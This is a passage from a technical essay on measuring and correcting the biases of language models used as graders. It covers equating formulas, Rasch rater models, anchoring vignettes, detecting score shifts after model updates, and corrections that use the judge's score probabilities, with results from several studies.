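The method gave the expected rating in about two thirds of the 69 test cases, and in 77% with a different embedding model. When language models rated the same texts directly, Claude got 87% right and GPT-4o 83%. Natural labels did 29 percentage points better than survey jargon.

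The paper's main argument for the embedding method is that it avoids having the same model write an answer and rate it. In a preregistered test with 345 answers, the variance of the errors was 0.21 when a language model gave the ratings and 0.87 with the embedding method. The paper describes the smaller figure as compression, but low variance isn't a fault in itself, since a perfect rater's errors would have none. The model's errors also tended to go in one direction, which is a more serious problem. GPT-4o's ratings of Claude's answers showed nearly the same compression as Claude's own ratings, so the compression wasn't a result of Claude rating its own writing.

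For grading, the equivalent would be a judge that writes an assessment and a separate method that turns it into a score. This would remove the judge's bias toward particular numbers, as long as the written assessment didn't have a similar bias. A judge that rarely gives a 1 may also rarely call an essay terrible. The survey experiment can't rule out such a bias in grading, because its texts were a respondent's opinions and not judgements of someone else's work.

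### One criterion at a time

Scoring each criterion separately may work better for models than for people. A person who has just scored an essay's organisation can't forget the essay before scoring its vocabulary, but a new call to a model doesn't contain the earlier score. The lack of lasting memory that makes training models difficult is therefore an advantage here.

Separate calls roughly halved the halo of Sunkavalli's judges in an exploratory test on 125 of the Brazilian essays. Halo fell for five of the six judges, but Sunkavalli didn't examine whether the separate scores were closer to the human ones. That needs its own test, because halo and accuracy are only weakly related in people. If separate calls only made a judge's scores for organisation and vocabulary noisier, the two sets of scores would become less alike, so halo would fall, but accuracy would fall too.

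Scoring each criterion in a separate call can also change how severe a judge is. One model in Padolsey's tests gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when that was the only criterion, but 4 when it scored several criteria together. A developer who switches to separate calls therefore shouldn't compare the new scores with the old ones, or keep the same pass mark, without first scoring some of the same work both ways. Separate calls also cost more. Each essay in Sunkavalli's test needed five calls instead of one.

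## Correcting scores afterwards: equating, rater models and monitoring

Even with a better prompt, a judge may score too harshly or give scores that are too close together. If people have scored some of the same work, a developer can correct the judge's scores with a formula. Testing organisations call this equating when it makes one rater's scores mean the same as another's.

### The formulas

The simplest correction is a mean offset, which adds the same number to every score:

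**corrected score = score + (human mean − judge's mean)**

Both means come from work that people and the judge have scored. The offset removes severity or leniency but leaves the spread of the scores as it was. Linear equating changes the spread too:

**corrected score = human mean + (human SD / judge's SD) × (score − judge's mean)**

Suppose people's scores for a set of essays average 6 with a standard deviation of 2, and the judge's average 5 with a standard deviation of 1. The offset changes a judge's score of 7 to 8 and a score of 4 to 5. Linear equating changes the 7 to 10 and leaves the 4 unchanged.

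Equipercentile equating matches percentiles instead:

**corrected score = the human score with the same share of scores at or below it**

If 90% of the judge's scores are 7 or lower and 90% of the human scores are 9 or lower, a 7 from the judge becomes a 9. This method can correct a judge that compresses only the top half of the scale, which a straight-line adjustment can't do. But it must estimate the whole shape of both distributions, so it needs more human-scored work.

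Standardising within a rater needs no human reference:

**standardised score = (score − rater's mean) / rater's SD**

This correction puts raters with different habits on a common scale, but it assumes that they all scored equally good and equally varied work. It would have failed in the German test that Eckes analysed, because some raters received better essays than others.

The many-facet Rasch model can handle unequal piles of essays if some shared work links the raters. The corrected score is what the model predicts a rater of average severity would give. In the earlier worked example, the severe rater's expected score of 3.2 and the lenient rater's 4.5 would both become 3.8. The correction shrinks as scores approach either end of the scale, so it can't push a score past the end, as an offset can.

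Offsets and linear equating only add a constant to one judge's scores or multiply them by a positive number, so they can't change how that judge ranks the essays or how strongly its scores correlate with human scores. Equipercentile equating can't reverse the order of two essays either. The Rasch model can't do so either if the same judges scored every essay on the same criteria, because it then ranks essays by their total scores.

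These methods therefore don't help a developer who wants one judge to pick the best of several answers. They matter when scores have to meet a pass mark, or when different judges scored different work. If a judge that is two points too harsh gives one essay a 5 and a judge that is one point too lenient gives another a 6, the corrected scores are 7 and 5.

### Calibration with human-scored essays

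Sunkavalli tested three of these corrections on the Brazilian essays, which are scored from 0 to 1000. The tests were not preregistered. In each of 200 rounds, Sunkavalli estimated the corrections from up to 100 human-scored essays and applied them to 400 others. The table gives the results for corrections estimated from 100 essays.

| Correction | Error on new essays | Wrongful fails | Wrongful passes |
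|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Mean offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear equating | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile equating | 178 | 14% | 14% |

The error is the root mean square difference from the human score, averaged over the 12 judges. The other columns are for Nova Lite, one of the harshest judges, with a pass mark of 600. Without correction, 56% of all essays passed on the human score but failed on Nova Lite's. The offset reduced this to 10%, but it also passed 16% that should have failed. About a quarter of the essays were still misclassified, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make pass/fail decisions unassisted.

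A few human-scored essays were enough for most of the improvement. When Sunkavalli estimated the offset from 10 essays, the error after correction was 167, compared with 162 for 30 essays and 160 for 100. The gap between a judge's score and the human score varies from essay to essay by about 160 points, so an offset estimated from 10 essays is typically wrong by about 50 points (160/√10). The squares of independent errors add, so this raises the total error only from 160 to about 168.

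Judges vary widely around the average. Sunkavalli's figures imply that removing the offset entirely would reduce Claude Sonnet 4.6's error from 243 to about 153, but Llama 3.3 70B's only from 183 to about 181. Sonnet would go from the largest error of the 12 judges to the smallest, so a developer who compared raw errors would reject it for a fault that is easy to correct.

Sunkavalli attributes the poor result of equipercentile equating to overfitting, but a simpler explanation is probably that equating gives a judge's scores the same spread as the human scores even though the two correlate only moderately. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, and their average correlation with a judge's scores is about .515. If corrected scores have the same mean and spread as the human scores, their error should be 180 × √(2 × (1 − .515)), or 177, which is almost exactly the error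 of equipercentile equating.

Linear equating as defined above should have the same error of 177, not 154. A regression would produce an error of 154 (180 × √(1 − .515²)), because it multiplies the slope in the linear formula by the correlation, which pulls every score towards the mean. Sunkavalli's "linear equating" was therefore probably a regression or something close to it.

Regression gives the smallest average error, but its corrected scores would be only about half as spread out as the human ones, so very few essays would get top or bottom marks. Matching the human spread gives about the right number of top marks, but with larger errors on individual essays. A developer has to decide whether smaller errors or a human-like spread matters more before choosing a formula.

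A correction also applies only to the setup in which it was estimated. When the judges gave one overall score instead of five separate ones, some judges' severity changed by up to 0.79 human standard deviations on the same essays. Temperature mattered much less, changing average scores by at most 9 points out of 1000.

### When the judge changes

An update to the model can make an old correction wrong. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays.

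| Change of model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would produce. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would see its pupils' average fall by 133 points, or 0.74 human standard deviations, even if they wrote as well as before. Estimating a separate offset for each version from 100 human-scored essays removed this false decline on average. In 95% of simulated cases, the remaining error was within 13 points.

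Agreement with human scores clearly changed after the update in four of the five cases. Sunkavalli had wrongly predicted that updates would change severity but not agreement, so that anyone who monitored only agreement would miss them. However, a change in agreement doesn't show whether the new version is harsher or more lenient, or by how much.

A more direct check is to have both versions score the same essays and test whether the average difference is zero. With 20 essays, this test detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in 4% to 6% of cases. Detecting the 19-point change between the Opus versions required about 100 essays.

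Those numbers follow from how much the difference between versions varies from essay to essay. The standard deviation of that difference was 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair. Even at 47, the average difference over 20 essays has a standard error of about 10.5 points, so a change of 19 points is hard to distinguish from chance. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 4.7.

This check needs the old version's scores but no human scores. Developers should store the old scores in advance, because a provider can withdraw a model without much warning, as happened with Sonnet 4 during Sunkavalli's study. Monitoring agreement does require human scores, and with 20 essays it caught the 133-point change only 77% of the time. Comparing averages would miss a new version that compresses the scale around the same mean, so it makes sense to compare standard deviations too.

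### What Rasch models show about model raters

Correcting for severity works best when a judge is about equally severe on everything it scores. A Rasch model can test this, because scores that depart from its predictions show where a single severity value is not enough.

Sunkavalli's judges had infit values between 0.11 and 0.78, where 1 is expected. Their scores for the five skills were too alike to be five independent judgements. Sunkavalli therefore used the rater model only descriptively and checked its severity results against plain averages.

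In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) studied how nine language models rated the hatefulness of social media comments. The models answered ten questions about each comment, ranging from whether it was respectful to whether it called for genocide. More than 11,000 people had already answered the same questions, and a Rasch model fitted to their answers provided estimates of how hateful each comment was and how difficult each question was. On this human scale, all nine language models rated comments as more hateful than the median person did. Across a larger set of 33 language models, the more capable ones tended to be less inclined to rate comments as hateful (a correlation of .52).

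Sachdeva and Boudol then gave every model a separate severity adjustment for each question, and 30 of the 90 adjustments were statistically significant. All nine models were more willing to call a comment hate speech than their overall severity predicted, but they were generally more reluctant to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. About 88% of both people and models called one comment about violence against disabled people violent, but 75% of people and only 11% of models called it genocidal. Correcting for a model's overall tendency to rate comments as hateful would lower all its ratings, including any genocide ratings that were already too low.

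The models also used some answer categories inconsistently. On a working scale, it takes a more hateful comment to move a rater from "agree" to "strongly agree" than from "neither" to "agree". The estimated thresholds for these moves were out of order on the dehumanisation, violence and genocide questions. When that happens, at least one category is not the most likely answer at any level of hatefulness, and the usual remedy is to merge it with a neighbour. The models' agreement with each other on the violence question was fairly high (.758, where 1 is perfect), so agreement alone would not have revealed the problem.

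The order of the questions also affected severity. Asking them in reverse made four of the nine models significantly less likely to give a more hateful rating. The odds of moving up one category fell by a factor of 1.31 for MiniMax M2.5 and 1.84 for GPT-OSS 120B.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* tests whether people and language models have trouble with the same cases. Eight people and 17 open-weight models rated 1,600 news summaries on four criteria, and the researchers fitted one Rasch model to the people and another to the language models. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at .37. For each summary and criterion, the researchers then averaged the size of the residuals, which are large when the raters' general habits don't explain the scores. These averages correlated at only .09 between people and language models.

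With only the three expert raters and the seven largest models, the correlation for quality rose to .69, but the correlation for residuals stayed at .09. Excluding badly fitting raters from the full panels lowered the residual correlation to .07. Weak judges therefore weren't the main reason for the mismatch in residuals. Some of it may be noise, since an average of three or eight human residuals is not very precise.

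The differences between criteria are clearer. For factual consistency, 75% of the summaries had residuals above the models' overall median, while 51% were above the equivalent human median. For coherence, the figures were 35% for models and 57% for people. Developers could send human raters the cases that are easy for people but hard for models, if they could identify them first. A classifier that used the texts' wording, length and similar features identified these cases only moderately well, scoring .63, where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

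### Fixed descriptions that everyone rates

Survey researchers have another way of correcting for differences in how people use a scale. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexican respondents, although Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in a free election.

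The respondents also rated five imaginary people on the same scale. One of them, Moses, lacks clean drinking water, cannot vote and thinks nobody in government cares. These descriptions are called anchoring vignettes, where "anchoring" means providing a fixed reference point, not biasing an estimate with a number. Everyone rates the same vignettes, so differences in their ratings show differences in how they use the scale.

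King and colleagues recoded each person's self-rating by where it fell among that person's own vignette ratings. With three vignettes, the new value is 1 if the self-rating is below the lowest vignette, 2 if it equals the lowest, 3 if it falls between the lowest and the middle one, and so on up to 7.

| | Own rating | Vignette ratings | Recoded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 3 | 2, 4, 5 | 3 |
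| Second respondent | 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 5 |

Both respondents gave themselves a 3, but the second gets a higher recoded value for rating the vignettes lower. Recoding reversed the comparison between the two countries. It also showed that 40% of the Chinese respondents thought they had less say than Moses.

The method assumes that people use the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for themselves, and that everybody understands each vignette in the same way. The first assumption may be easier to meet with a language-model judge, because the vignettes would be benchmark examples that it scores with the same prompt as any other work. The second could fail if, for example, one judge gave a long benchmark example credit for its length and another did not.

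With two vignettes and a continuous scale, the correction becomes a short formula:

**corrected score = (score − score of weak example) / (score of strong example − score of weak example)**

The weak example gets a 0 and the strong one a 1, whatever the judge's offset and slope. If a judge gives both examples the same score, the formula divides by zero and the judge's scores can't be corrected. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* offers methods for choosing more informative vignettes. A judge should also score each example in a separate call, because an earlier score in the prompt could act as an anchor.

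No one appears to have published a trial of vignettes with language-model judges. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* comes closest, using answers known to be right or wrong to fix the ends of a quality scale. Without the answer key, four judges gave the right answers an average of 3.91 out of 5 and the wrong ones 2.32. With the key, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. The study used the averages obtained with the key to fix its scale, although the judges rated all the other answers without it.

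This may break the first assumption. Under the two-example formula, a right answer that got 3.91 without the key would have a corrected score of 0.70 instead of 1, and a wrong answer that got 2.32 would have 0.22 instead of 0. The study's own model is more complex, but a trial of vignettes should give the judge the same information for every piece it scores.

### Using the judge's probabilities

Language models also allow two corrections that have no close human equivalent. The first is to use the mean of the judge's score distribution instead of the most probable score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* tested both scoring methods with four judges on sets of answers where the better one was known. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

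Most of the mean's advantage over the most probable score comes from breaking ties. When GPT-4o scored single answers from 1 to 9 without first writing an explanation, its accuracy on one benchmark was 84% with the most probable score and 88% with the mean. The most probable scores tied for 17% of the pairs, and the mean picked the better answer in 72% of those. Since a tie counts as half right, breaking the ties raised accuracy on these pairs from 50% to 72%, which accounts for 3.7 of the 4 points (0.17 × 22). Using the mean can therefore improve a judge's ranking of answers, which equating cannot do. A longer scale did not reduce the ties, as GPT-4o's most probable scores tied for 20% of the pairs on a scale from 1 to 99.

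Asking for an explanation before the score can reduce the benefit of using the mean. The explanation commits the model to one line of reasoning, so its probabilities concentrate on fewer scores. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution fell from about 10% of the scale to 4%. When judges gave scores and the researchers used the mean, leaving out the explanation improved accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons. These were older models, so the result may not hold for current reasoning models. The mean can also compress the scale, so a developer who needs accurate levels should equate the means afterwards.

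The second method, from *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measures a model's preference for certain numbers by asking it for random ones. The researchers gave each model ten differently worded requests for a random number within the range of the scale and averaged the probabilities it assigned to each number. A model without preferences would give them all the same probability. The correction makes favoured numbers less likely as scores:

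**new probability of a score ∝ original probability / (its probability as a random number)<sup>λ</sup>**

The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to sum to one. λ sets the strength of the correction, from 0 for none to 1 for full. Suppose a judge gives an essay a 3 with probability 0.5, a 4 with 0.4 and a 5 with 0.1. When asked for a random number from 1 to 5, it picks 3 half the time and each of the others an eighth of the time. With λ at 1, the essay's score probabilities become 0.2, 0.64 and 0.16, and the mean rises from 3.6 to 3.96.

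The researchers tested five small open models, using human-scored examples to choose λ for each. The method worked best when the request for a random number came after the instructions for the scoring task. The table shows the average rank correlation with human scores.

| Task | No correction | Random numbers, with task instructions | Empty input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of answers | .13 | .14 | .16 |
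| Coherence of summaries | .34 | .38 | .37 |
| Similarity of sentences | .62 | .72 | .68 |
| Relatedness of sentences | .56 | .62 | .63 |

The last column shows results for an older method, which measures a model's bias by having it score a placeholder such as "N/A". Neither method was better on all four tasks. Much of the gain on sentence similarity came from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose correlation rose from .07 to .47. The average for the other four models rose only from .75 to .78.

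Adding the task instructions also changed which numbers the models preferred, so a model's number preferences can't be measured once and used for every task. The method barely helped with helpfulness scores because the models' excess of 3s there didn't come from a preference for that number.

### Errors that remain

Sunkavalli's offsets couldn't remove a judge's disagreements with people about particular essays, which is one reason the error stayed at 160 points. Averaging several judges can reduce these disagreements if the judges don't make the same mistakes.

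Anchoring is hard to correct afterwards because its effect depends on what else was in the prompt. In the experiment with prior scores, GPT-4.1's score for one summary dropped by about 0.8 points after the lowest prior score and hardly at all after the highest. Adding the average drop of 0.43 back to every score would leave the summary's score about 0.4 points too low in the first case and about 0.4 too high in the second.

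If the developer has recorded the earlier score and knows the judge's anchoring index, the pull can in principle be reversed:

**score without the anchor = (score − index × anchor) / (1 − index)**

For example, a judge with an index of one third that gives a 5 after seeing a 3 would have given a 6 without seeing it. But the index is rarely known well enough to make this correction. For that one summary, GPT-4.1's index ranged from about 0 to 0.51, depending on the prompt.

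The pull can also differ in direction between judges. When *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* showed judges other people's opinions of a question, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings if those opinions were all correct and lower ratings if they were all wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite. Qwen2.5-7B barely reacted on one benchmark but followed Mistral's pattern on the other two. A developer would have to estimate a separate correction for each judge, task and kind of context. Removing the earlier scores or opinions from the prompt avoids the problem.
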